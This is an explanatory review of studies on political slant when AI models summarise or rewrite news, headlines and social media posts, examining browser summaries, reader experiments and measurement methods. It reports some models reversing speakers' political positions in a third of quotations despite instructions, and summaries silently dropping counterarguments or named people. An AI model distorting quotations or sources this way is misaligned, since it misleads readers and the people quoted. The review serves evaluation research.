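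That alone would predict the same gap for Democrats. The researchers explain the difference by arguing that articles critical of Republicans tend to focus only on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans, and shortening a text removes side themes first. As evidence, they note that 27 per cent of the articles critical of Democrats also favour Republicans, while only 14 per cent of those critical of Republicans also favour Democrats.

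This is plausible, but the overlap is too small to explain the whole gap between 33 and 23 per cent. For it to do so, the browsers would have to tone down the criticism in about 93 per cent of the mixed articles and only 11 per cent of the rest. Xia and colleagues themselves say that the articles explain the asymmetry "at least partially".

The articles alone can't explain why Edge treated left and right so differently, because all three browsers summarised the same articles and only Edge showed so large a difference. The researchers compared 15 sets of summaries and found that Edge sometimes described pro-Republican articles in a more detached way. For example, Comet reported that an article "argues" that blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether" he was responsible. Edge also usually opens by promising a "clear, concise summary", but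 it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 per cent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 per cent of pro-Democratic ones.

The word "neutral" appears far too rarely to produce a 19-point gap, but it is a clue that something in Edge's model or its instructions responds to pro-Republican content. The researchers had no access to either, so they could not trace the cause.

The example from Edge also suggests that some of the measured reduction in slant may come from attribution alone. GPT-5.2's instructions were to ignore viewpoints that the author of a text "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". That rule is sensible for a news report, but a summary can turn nearly everything in an article into a viewpoint that it describes. Once the summary attributes a column's argument to the columnist, it could count as centre under this rule, even though the reader meets the same argument and no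 other.

### The outlet still matters

The summaries also tended to shift towards the outlet's usual lean. Among centre articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 per cent got a right-leaning summary and 1 per cent a left-leaning one. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6 per cent got a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. The browsers were more likely to soften an article that went against its outlet's usual politics. They gave a more neutral summary to 62 per cent of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42 per cent of those in centrist outlets.

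A browser can identify the site it is summarising, so its model may be relying on what it has learned about the outlet. A centre article in a right-leaning paper may also contain slightly more right-wing material, which becomes more prominent in a shorter text. Random rating errors could also produce some of this pattern. The audit can't separate these explanations, but giving a browser the same article under two mastheads would be a simple test of the first.

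Compression can make parts of an article more prominent, as Xia and colleagues found when they looked at articles whose summaries expressed more fear or negativity than the original. One MSNBC article discussed the promised "DOGE dividend checks" over 20 paragraphs, with background, arithmetic and quotations from both sides, but its summaries opened with the flat claim that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. The article supports this claim, but the summaries left out the discussion around it.

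Outright error seems to be a smaller problem. GPT-5.5 rated 83 per cent of the sentences in an average summary as supported by the source article and 2.5 per cent as contradicted by it. Most of the rest contained a detail that could not be confirmed from the article. Accuracy was almost the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

### What can 100 checked texts support?

GPT-5.2 produced all the slant ratings, so the findings depend on how well Xia and colleagues tested it. Two people rated 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and gave the same label 79 per cent of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. GPT-5.2 matched one of them 80 per cent of the time, about as often as they matched each other.

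GPT-5.2's macro-F1 was only 0.47, probably in part because the extreme categories are so rare. The model rated just 15 of the 13,777 articles −2, so a sample of 25 would contain few or none of them, and a single mistake can reduce a tiny category's F1 score to zero. An ordinal version of F1, which penalises near misses less, was 0.90, so the model and the person disagreed mostly about neighbouring categories and hardly ever confused left with right.

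This suggests that the model's ratings are more reliable for the direction of slant than for changes in it. When a slanted article becomes neutral, its rating usually moves by one step, from −1 or 1 to 0, which is the same size as the errors the model makes.

The sample is also small. With 100 independent texts, an observed accuracy of 80 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 71 to 87 per cent. The real range is wider because these texts were not independent. They came in sets of one article and three summaries. The researchers don't report accuracy separately for articles and summaries. At the same observed accuracy, the range for the 25 articles alone would be about 61 to 91 per cent. A random sample of 25 would also contain only four or five right-leaning articles, too few to tell whether the model rates left- and right-leaning articles equally well.

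The validation therefore gives little support to precise figures such as 28.3 and 33.3 per cent, or to the five-point difference between them. The contrast between Edge and Chrome is better supported. GPT-5.2 labelled the same right-leaning articles once for both browsers, then found that 53 per cent of them had less slanted summaries in Edge and 28 per cent in Chrome. It would have to misread something specific to Edge's style of writing to create that gap by mistake.

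A model's rating may also differ from what readers notice. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested lightly edited headlines. Six models simulating readers predicted a clear effect that human readers did not show.

### Why did an earlier study find a Democratic tilt?

Two years before the browser audit, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*. They collected 20,344 articles from Google News on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and had LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Google's PaLM 2 summarise them. Each model summarised every article three times, once without political instructions, once from a pro-Democratic perspective and once from a pro-Republican perspective.

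The researchers did not rate any of these texts as left or right. They asked which of the two partisan versions was harder to tell apart from the default summary. They trained one classifier to distinguish default from pro-Democratic summaries and another to distinguish default from pro-Republican ones, then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

polarization index = accuracy (Democratic or default?) − accuracy (Republican or default?)

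A negative index means the default summaries were more like the Democratic versions. For PaLM 2's summaries of abortion stories, for example, the accuracies were 66.8 and 69.2 per cent, giving an index of −2.4.

The average over all models and topics was −2.8. LLaMA had the largest average tilt at −4.9, and the largest single figure was PaLM 2's −9.5 on guns. Vicuna's average was almost exactly zero, but this doesn't show that it was neutral. Vicuna barely changed its summaries when asked to take a side, so its default summaries were bound to be about equally close to both partisan versions. On abortion, the classifiers could identify its partisan summaries only 52 to 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

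The opposite problem could affect the other models. Suppose a model writes its default summaries without slant but gives a cruder imitation of a Republican than of a Democrat. The Republican versions will stand out more, and the index will be negative. It will also be negative if the articles themselves lean left and the model summarises them faithfully. Vijay and colleagues did not measure the slant of the original articles, so their index can't show whether the models added any.

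This difference in measures is probably the main reason the two studies seem to disagree. A browser's summary can be less slanted than the left-leaning article it is based on and still sound more like a Democrat than a Republican.

The choice of topics may also contribute. Vijay and colleagues chose five of the most divisive issues in American politics, while the browser audit covers 19 topics, including the economy and foreign affairs. On some of the shared issues, the browser summaries did move left. Among centre articles on abortion, 10 per cent got a left-leaning summary and 4 per cent a right-leaning one. The figures were 10 and 2 per cent for immigration, and 14 and 3 per cent for a topic that combined gender with diversity policy. Topic choice doesn't explain the results on guns, where the browser summaries moved right overall but Vijay and colleagues found their strongest Democratic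 tilt.

The four models in the earlier study date from 2023, and three are tiny by current standards. Newer models may well be more even-handed, but nobody has applied the same measure to both generations. The 2024 result is best treated as a finding about early small models, based on an indirect measure, rather than about AI summaries in general.

### Merging several articles into one

A model that summarises reports from several outlets can also slant the news by taking more from one outlet than from another. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on sets of articles about the same event, with at least one article in each set from a left, a centre and a right outlet. It found that the models used too little of the centrist material and too much of the partisan material, which looks like the reverse of what the browsers did.

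This finding could be right, but their evidence for it is weak. To decide which side a sentence came from, they used a version of BERT trained on the AllSides dataset of Baly and colleagues, the kind of classifier that is least reliable on text in a language model's style. It also had to classify some of the text one sentence at a time, and the source articles were labelled according to their outlets.

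Huang and colleagues tried four prompts instructing models to be fair, using a medium-sized model from each of three families, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The most dependable prompt was a list of steps that told the model to identify the different viewpoints, represent them in proportion and keep its own opinions out. But in all three families, the fairness prompts led to summaries that mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the source articles, a finding that does not depend on the BERT classifier. A model may be making its summary look fairer by leaving out some of the people who disagree.

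The prompts also did little to preserve how positively or negatively the sources wrote about particular people and organisations. Changing the order of the articles had no significant effect, and the largest model in a family did not reliably give the fairest summaries.

### Headlines, by models and by editors

There is much less evidence about headlines. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) had five models write new headlines for news reports about a single event, Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They worded the request in 12 ways, such as asking for a "clear, unbiased" headline or an "AP-style" one.

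To measure slant, the researchers converted each headline into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between a typical left-wing and a typical right-wing headline. These positions correlated with human ratings at 0.76. The new headlines significantly strengthened the original's lean in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash strengthened it most often, at 5.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 least often, at 0.5 per cent.

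These percentages count only statistically significant shifts, so smaller changes of emphasis could be much more common. One of the reversals shows how hard it is to define slant in a story like this. The model rewrote the headline "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate" as "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The new headline moves attention from the residents to Trump and is worse for him, but it also adds the fact that the claims had no basis.

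Raman and colleagues count a headline as harmful if it repeats the claim without correcting it, as 18.5 per cent of the models' headlines did. But a left–right measure may well record a correction as a move to the left. Any plain report of an embarrassing fact can likewise be accurate and still be rated as slanted.

All five models also mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity more often than the original headlines had, a change that no left–right scale would measure.

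*The MediaSpin Dataset* offers a rough human baseline for such figures, with 78,910 headlines that five news organisations changed after publication. According to its labels, the edit added slant in 33,669 cases and removed it in 3,242. Editors added loaded wording five times as often as they removed it, but they were more likely to fill in missing information than to take information out.

Human editors added slant ten times as often as they removed it, while the browsers reduced it nearly four times as often as they added it. This comparison may overstate the browsers' advantage, for several reasons. One is that GPT-3.5-turbo assigned the labels, and its most common mistake was to report that an edit had added bias when it had removed some. That mistake is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance among human editors, since about 45 per cent of the "added" labels would have to be reversed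 for additions and removals to be equal. But the true ratio for human editors could be much lower than ten.

In this dataset, "slant" also covers more than favouring the left or the right, so an edit can add slant without helping any party. Three quarters of the headlines come from The Washington Post, and someone had a reason to change every headline in the dataset, perhaps to attract more clicks. One edit turned "At Auction, Vehicles With Fatal Flaws" into "Buying at a Used Car Auction? What You Don't Know Could Kill You". A summary button isn't meant to attract clicks. The dataset does show that the alternative to a model's headline is often another rewritten headline with its own biases, rather than a neutral original. A proper comparison would give editors and models the same headlines and instructions.

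### Summaries written to order

The studies described so far did not tell models to favour a side, except in the partisan versions that Vijay and colleagues used for comparison. Kennedy and colleagues tested steered rewriting in the second half of their study, whose classification results appeared earlier. They took 1,000 AllSides articles, balanced between left, centre and right, and had each of nine models write four one-line summaries of every article: one faithful to the article, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled all the summaries.

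The table shows how often Gemini's label matched the instruction or, for the faithful summaries, the article's own AllSides label.

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |

Grok 4 followed partisan instructions best, beating Claude by 11 points on the left and 22 on the right. With 1,000 summaries for each instruction, these gaps are far too large to be chance. The four smaller open models did much worse. The best of them, Ministral 3, reached 72 per cent on the left but only 17 per cent on the right, and none of the other three exceeded 25 per cent on the left or 10 per cent on the right.

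Every model did better with left targets than with right ones. When a summary missed its target, Gemini nearly always labelled it centre rather than the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues see this as the same centre-collapse they found in classification. They again suggest that caution from safety training may be the cause, but they did not test this.

These results depend on Gemini's ratings, and Gemini was a weak judge of the original articles. It matched only 47 per cent of the AllSides labels in the classification test and tended to choose centre. That makes two columns of the table almost uninformative. A rater that often chooses centre will tend to rate centrist summaries as centre, whoever wrote them. And even a summary that preserved an article's slant perfectly would be expected to receive a matching label only about 47 per cent of the time, the same rate as the original articles.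 The commercial models' 41 to 44 per cent is close to that rate, so the faithful summaries may have kept nearly all the slant that Gemini could detect.

The results in the left and right columns are more reliable, because these summaries are deliberately one-sided and so easier to label than ordinary news, and because the same rater scored both Grok and Claude. It is much less clear that models are worse at writing from the right. They may be, but Gemini might also have a higher threshold for labelling a text right-leaning than left-leaning, and one rater isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Ratings by people, or by a second model, would help. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of encyclopedia articles, used a panel of different models and concluded that the choice of model judge materially affects the result.

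The left–right gap also seems inconsistent with the 2024 study by Vijay and colleagues, which found default summaries harder to tell apart from the Democratic version than from the Republican one. If right-steered summaries stay close to the centre, the reverse should be true. Neither result refutes the other, because the 2024 study used older models and its measure responds to any difference in wording, political or not. But the mismatch is a reason not to treat either result as a general rule about language models.

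### Do a model's own opinions get into the text?

Many language models give left-leaning answers when asked for their political views, and the same views might colour their rewriting. The best test so far uses social media posts, not news. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford, asked nine models to improve posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning. In a second task, the models turned short arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, into posts.

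Five classifiers for each topic scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with posts that people had labelled. The researchers then subtracted the original's score from the edited version's. Where they had enough posts, they used equal numbers for and against each topic, so the shifts would roughly cancel out if a model only made every post more forceful.

When rewriting posts, Gemma 3 12B, the model described in most detail, moved them significantly towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models showed broadly similar patterns. The topics include both Clinton and Trump, so this is not a simple shift to the left. Part of it may be a tendency to make any post sound more positive about its subject.

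The main results exclude posts whose stance the model reversed, on the assumption that users would not publish them. Including these posts made little difference. Reversals can still happen, especially when a text passes through several tools. *Stance Drift* (2026) gives an example of a text that agreed that people should abandon AI and came out strongly disagreeing.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write its own statement on every topic and scored it the same way. Models whose statements were more favourable to a topic tended to push other people's posts further in that direction, but the correlation was moderate (0.41). On atheism, the models' own statements were positive, yet the models made people's posts more negative.

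Yoo and Shin found an even sharper mismatch in invented news stories. GPT-4o picked the left-wing statement 98 per cent of the time when it had to choose between pairs of political statements, but 47 per cent of the articles it wrote from ten interview statements leaned right. A version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the left-wing statement 95 per cent of the time, but 62 per cent of its articles leaned left. Asking a model for its political opinions is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it writes.

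Their other results are less informative about rewriting. Seven models wrote 10,850 articles. Depending on the model, only 6.5 to 23.9 per cent of the articles based on evenly balanced statements were neutral, but the prompt had told the models that they were journalists with no obligation to be neutral. More worryingly, the models reversed the speaker's political position in 33 to 38 per cent of quotations, despite an explicit instruction not to distort them. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the researchers had checked its scores against human ratings on only one topic, immigration, using articles by a single model. If the figure is even roughly right, quotations need checking most when a newsroom uses a model to draft articles from interview material.

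The company that deploys a model can also shape its behaviour. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the "Explain this post" button on X, which uses Grok to add three sentences of context to a user's post. They ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 sentences. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the sentences supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it, compared with more than half and 4 per cent for pro-life posts.

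They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The difference between pro-life and pro-choice posts stopped being statistically significant only when they removed the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".

These sentences add context to a post rather than rewrite it, and 78 posts on one issue is a small sample. But the experiment traces a political asymmetry to a single line in a company's instructions, which the browser audit could not do. A similar line might explain why Edge softens right-leaning articles more than left-leaning ones. Outsiders could run the same test if Microsoft published Edge's instructions.

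## Do readers find the rewritten version less biased?

An article's slant rating can change without readers noticing a difference. Xia and colleagues found that browsers often reduce the slant of an article, based on GPT-5.2's ratings of both versions. People who open a summary in a browser usually don't see the original, so they can't compare the two. The change may also be too small to matter to them. A rater looking for loaded words will notice that "slashes" has become "cuts", but someone skimming the headline may conclude from either word that the government is hurting poor families. Readers also have opinions about the topic and the outlet, and strong partisans can see even fair coverage as hostile to their side.

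The rating can still support a claim that a summary uses less loaded language than the article, regardless of how readers react. But to support a claim that the public will find the summary fairer, the rating has to predict what the public perceives. This needs to be tested separately, even if the rating agrees well with trained raters.

Readers' reactions can't replace the rating either, since a rewrite may seem fair only because it hides its slant well.

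### One headline in three versions

Feroz and Kunst ran two experiments on this question and registered their hypotheses in advance. They took 20 recent opinion pieces from the left-leaning channel MSNBC and asked 121 conservatives how trustworthy they found each headline and the line of text below it. For the experiments, they used the ten pieces that scored lowest, with averages between 3.38 and 4.01 on a seven-point scale.

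OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) rewrote these ten in two ways. In the first experiment, it could only replace emotionally charged words with milder ones. In the second, it could rephrase whole sentences, with instructions to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style". Both prompts included instructions to keep the facts and any legitimate criticism.

| Version | Headline | Line below the headline |
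|---|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" | The White House is "targeting" making it easier for businesses to discriminate when hiring |
| Word-swapped | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" | The same, with "aiming at" instead of "targeting" |
| Reframed | Describes Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination" | The aim is to "simplify hiring regulations", which could permit discrimination |

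The word-swapped headline makes the same accusation as the original, though one of the swaps isn't a true synonym. The article is about an executive order, and an order that weakens a law does more than criticise it. The reframed version changes much more, because it presents the accusation as the view of unnamed people and separates the policy's purpose from its possible effects.

### Milder words, same reaction

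In the first experiment, 176 Republican participants each read all ten headlines. For each headline, they were randomly assigned either the original or the word-swapped version. After reading each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy it was, whether it told the whole story and how open they were to considering its perspective. At the end, they went through the headlines again and rated each one's bias against conservatives from 0 to 6.

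Word swaps had no significant effect on any of these ratings. Perceived bias fell by 0.09 points and trust rose by 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval for trust was fairly narrow (−0.07 to 0.17), so the experiment would probably have detected a change large enough to matter to a publisher.

Trust varied far more with participants' familiarity with the topic than with the wording. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity went with a rise of 0.87 points in trust, though this is only a correlation.

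Another 100 conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side and rated each version's bias from 0 to 100. They gave the originals 63.1 and the word-swapped versions 59.4, a small but statistically clear difference. So people can see the change when they compare the versions directly. On the main experiment's 0 to 6 scale, the difference would be about 0.22 points, at the limit of what that experiment could rule out. The two results are therefore compatible with a real effect that is too small to notice in ordinary reading.

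When studies rate an article and its rewrite as a pair, raters can notice changes that readers who see only one version would miss, so the ratings may not show whether those readers would find the rewrite less biased.

Feroz and Kunst also tested whether word swaps worked better for some people than for others. One of the 12 tests was significant. Participants who scored low on cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt to new information, became slightly more open to the article's perspective. This is weak evidence, because the chance of at least one significant result in 12 independent tests would be 46 per cent even if there were no real effects.

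### Reframing moved conservatives and did not annoy liberals

The second experiment, in July 2025, used the same ten headlines with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, for 3,480 trials. Each group rated bias against its own side.

This time, conservatives did rate the reframed headlines as less biased than the originals, by 0.34 points. They also rated them 0.37 points more trustworthy and 0.15 points closer to telling the whole story. Across both groups, openness to the article's perspective rose by 0.19 points. These effects are modest, since 0.37 points is about 6 per cent of the scale's range, but they are clearly larger than those of the word swaps.

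Liberals did not resent having their own side's argument toned down. Their ratings of bias against liberals changed by only 0.03 points, and their trust in the headlines rose by 0.16 points. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for bias and trust, but not for openness or completeness.

Reframing raised trust in the headlines most among people who distrust the media. The increase was 0.36 points among participants one standard deviation below the average in media trust and 0.17 points among those one standard deviation above it. Feroz and Kunst suggest that people who already trusted the media had fewer objections to the original headlines, so reframing had less room to raise their trust. How strongly participants identified with their political side made no detectable difference.

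The researchers conclude that perceived bias depends mostly on how a headline frames an issue, and much less on single words. The results fit this, but only the second prompt mentioned conservatives, so some of the gain may have come from aiming at that audience. A prompt that asked for reframing without naming an audience would help separate the two explanations.

The rewrites may have changed the meaning of the headlines as well as their slant. Other conservatives compared each rewrite with its original and reported a change in the factual claims in 24 per cent of their judgements for word swaps and 38 per cent for reframing. The effects remained when Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how similar in meaning people thought the versions were. This suggests that changes in meaning don't explain the effects, but ten headlines are too few for the adjustment to rule this out.

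### Neutral, or slanted the other way?

Prompting a model for "a conservative communication style" doesn't sound like a request for neutrality. The reframed line about hiring regulations gives the government's own account of its purpose, just as "reins in" presents a welfare cut the way a finance minister would. One example in the prompt changes "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" to "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". The original is a columnist's warning. The new version leaves out who is concerned, so readers can't tell whether the critics are judges or spokespeople for the other party.

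The headlines may have moved right without becoming conservative, since all ten began well to the left and the reframed versions still report the criticism. If the rewriting had produced a conservative slant, we would expect liberals to see more bias against their side, and they did not. But neither group rated the headlines on a left–right scale, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the new versions were in the centre or still somewhat left.

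One test would be to give the same prompt a headline that is already neutral. If the result leans right, the prompt adds slant, and the earlier rewrites looked neutral only because that slant offset MSNBC's. Another would be to rewrite Fox News headlines in "a liberal communication style" and see whether conservatives accept them as readily as liberals accepted the rewritten MSNBC headlines. Feroz and Kunst caution that this reversal might cause a backlash, even though the original rewriting did not.

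It also depends on what neutral means. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define it by the approval of people on both sides of an issue. They start by discarding any text if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. From what is left, they choose the text with the smallest gap in approval:

gap = |approval on one side − approval on the other side|

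Suppose 70 per cent of liberals and 30 per cent of conservatives approve of an original headline, 60 and 55 per cent approve of a balanced rewrite, and 50 per cent of each group approve of a vague one. The vague rewrite has no gap in approval, but the balanced one counts as the neutral choice because a larger share of both groups approves of it. Considering the level of approval as well as the gap is useful for judging rewritten news, because a model can easily avoid slant by saying very little.

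By this standard, the reframed MSNBC headlines are probably an improvement. Trust rose on both sides, especially among conservatives, who presumably started with less. A prompt that named no side might have raised trust more on both sides, so these headlines may not be the most neutral versions possible.

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on chatbot answers about 20 American political issues, collecting 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best most often. Approval of these answers differed by less than 5 per cent between the two sides on average, and people liked them almost as much as answers that took their own side.

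The researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided disputes about facts. News has to cover factual disputes too, and in those stories the version with the most equal approval may be falsely balanced. Feroz and Kunst raise a related problem with their own method. They did not check whether the MSNBC headlines were accurate, and a rewrite that makes readers more receptive to a true story would presumably do the same for a false one.

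### Six models predict the readers' reactions

Testing every rewrite on people is expensive, so a model that could stand in for them would be useful. Feroz and Kunst tried this by simulating each participant with o3-mini. They gave the model the participant's age, gender, race, media trust, cognitive flexibility, political identification and familiarity with each headline. They then showed it the same versions of the headlines and asked it the same questions.

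The table compares how much ratings from real and simulated conservatives changed between the original and the rewrite, in scale points. The reframing figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a joint analysis of people and simulated participants.

| Rating | Word swaps: people | Word swaps: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
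| Trustworthiness | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Openness to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

For word swaps, the o3-mini simulation predicted clear improvements on all four measures, but people's ratings showed none. Five other OpenAI models (o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) made the same error on every measure, so it is unlikely to have arisen only because o3-mini was rating its own rewrites.

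The predictions for reframing were better. They were in the right direction, and the one for trust was fairly close, but the predicted fall in perceived bias was two and a half times too large. All six models also wrongly predicted that reframing would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side, and three wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals.

Newer models did no better. GPT-5 overestimated the effect of reframing by more than any other model on three of the four measures. But all six models come from one company, and later models or models from other developers may predict people's reactions better.

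The models probably failed because their responses depend too much on wording and too little on what a reader brings to a headline. In the first experiment, familiarity with the topic had almost no relation to trust among the simulated participants (0.03 points, compared with 0.87 for people), even though the prompt included it. Similarly, when Wessel and colleagues changed the definition of bias, the models' ratings shifted more than people's did.

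Simulated results can also look more certain than they are. The interval around the trust effect for word swaps was less than half as wide for simulated participants as for people. The simulated interval reflects how consistently the model answers. A researcher could narrow it further by generating more participants, but that wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how people will react.

A team that tested its rewrites only on simulated readers would therefore have approved the word swaps, which had no effect on human readers. It might also have rejected the reframing for fear of upsetting liberals. The simulation ranked reframing above word swaps, as people did, so it may still be useful for choosing which prompts to try first, but it can't show that the chosen prompt works.

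### Paragraphs and whole articles

Headlines are an unusual case, because the reader has no further text to check them against. The evidence on longer texts is mixed.

In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite paragraphs of American crime reporting that a model had flagged as biased. Five people rated each rewritten paragraph, and the new versions were less biased on average by both their ratings and the model's. This result looks more encouraging than that of the word-swap experiment, but the task was different. The raters were asked to look for bias, which makes them more like trained raters than ordinary readers, and they were not chosen for disliking the outlet.

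Two of the three prompts dealt with biased language in quotations as well as in the reporter's own words. To avoid altering a quotation, the model had to remove it and paraphrase what the person had said. This may well lower the bias rating, but it isn't faithful rewriting, because the exact words of a politician or a police chief can be the news.

Khatiwada and colleagues tested a whole article about local emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the American disaster agency. They used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to produce four versions, combining a neutral or highly emotional tone with balanced or one-sided framing. The one-sided versions left out opposing views. In August 2025, 180 Americans each read one of the four versions, and another 45 read the original. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales.

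| Version | Biased | Trustworthy | Arguments favour one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral tone, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral tone, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional tone, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional tone, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

None of the differences between versions was reliable. Readers of the emotional article thought the arguments were slightly more one-sided in the balanced version than in the version with the opposing views removed. The political scientists who reviewed the rewrites could see the changes, but they had read the original and knew what was missing.

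The tone did affect how readers felt. On a five-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for both emotional versions, and anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the emotional, one-sided version. So a rewrite can change how readers feel without seeming more biased to them, and a survey that measured only perceived bias would not have detected this.

The similar bias ratings across versions are only limited evidence that rewriting made no difference. With 45 readers per version, the study could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences. Participants also rated the same article as both quite biased and quite trustworthy, so they may have been agreeing with every question. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 written answers, including some that were off-topic or clearly written by AI. Some participants may not have read the article closely enough to judge its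 bias.

After the first round of ratings, the researchers told participants that a language model had modified the article, showed them the original and asked the same questions again. Trust fell from 5.33 to 5.08, while perceived bias did not change reliably. According to the paper's abstract, disclosure modestly improved trust, but the results show this small drop.

Even the drop may not be due to disclosure alone, because participants had also just seen the original and were answering for the second time. A cleaner test would be to tell half the readers about the AI before they rate the article and tell the other half nothing. This would also be closer to how a labelled browser summary works.

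### Asking the public to rate slant

In a much larger study, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models about 30 contentious political topics. They then had ordinary Americans compare the answers head to head without being told which model wrote them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments.

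The raters judged chatbot answers, not news, so the results don't show how a model treats an article. Hall's justification for the method also applies to news, however. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, he argues that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer to measure against, so researchers should compare texts with one another and let the public judge. He adds that models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings, which is a problem for companies that use their models to check themselves.

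Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. The two groups mostly disagreed about how strong the slant was, unlike the Stanford students who thought the same broadcasts favoured opposite sides.

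Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and some users may have been responding to these signals of fairness as much as to a fairer choice of arguments. Such words are mostly harmless in an answer about the death penalty, but a news summary that called a settled fact "complex" would be less accurate, and readers might still prefer it. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that what users think is neutral may not always be factually correct.

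Unlike a chatbot answer, rewritten news has an original to compare it with. A study could hide the outlet's name, show some readers one version and others both, and ask them all which party the text favours. Readers usually see only one version, so the first group's answers would show how they perceive the rewrite in ordinary use. The second group's answers would show whether readers can detect the change at all. For summaries, a third group would need to read the full article first, because only they could notice what the model left out.

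## How can two models be compared fairly?

A publisher choosing between two models to rewrite its headlines will want to know which one changes their slant less, or which removes more of it. Published figures are rarely enough to decide this because studies use different articles, instructions, scales and raters, so the publisher needs to run both models on the same material. This isn't a large experiment, but several small decisions can change which model scores better.

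### The same headlines and the same instruction

The first step is to choose original headlines that balance slant and topic. A set of 450 could have 15 for each combination of three slants (left, centre and right) and ten topics. Without this balance, an effect of topic could be mistaken for an effect of slant. If most right-leaning headlines were about crime and most left-leaning ones about abortion, a model that toned down crime stories would seem to be toning down headlines because they leaned right.

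Both models then rewrite every headline, which gives a more precise comparison than using separate sets. Suppose model A softens 30 per cent of 300 slanted headlines and model B softens 35 per cent. If each model had a separate set of 300, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be 7.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With the same headlines, the two models will probably succeed on many of the same ones. If B alone softens 10 per cent of the headlines and A alone softens 5 per cent, the margin shrinks to 4.3 points.

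The models should also get the same length limit and the same instruction, which has to say whether the rewrite should be faithful or neutral. This is impossible with finished products because they come with their own hidden instructions. Xia and colleagues therefore compared products rather than models, and the conditions were not quite equal because they used Edge with an institutional subscription and the other two browsers without one.

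A model's refusal to rewrite a headline should count as a result. Dropping the headline for both models, as the browser audit did with its articles, hides any difference in what they refuse.

Each model should rewrite each headline several times, because its output varies. But rewrites of the same headline tend to get similar slant ratings, so they add much less information than rewrites of different headlines. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.6, five rewrites of one headline carry about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Once a researcher has a few rewrites per headline, adding headlines is more useful than adding rewrites.

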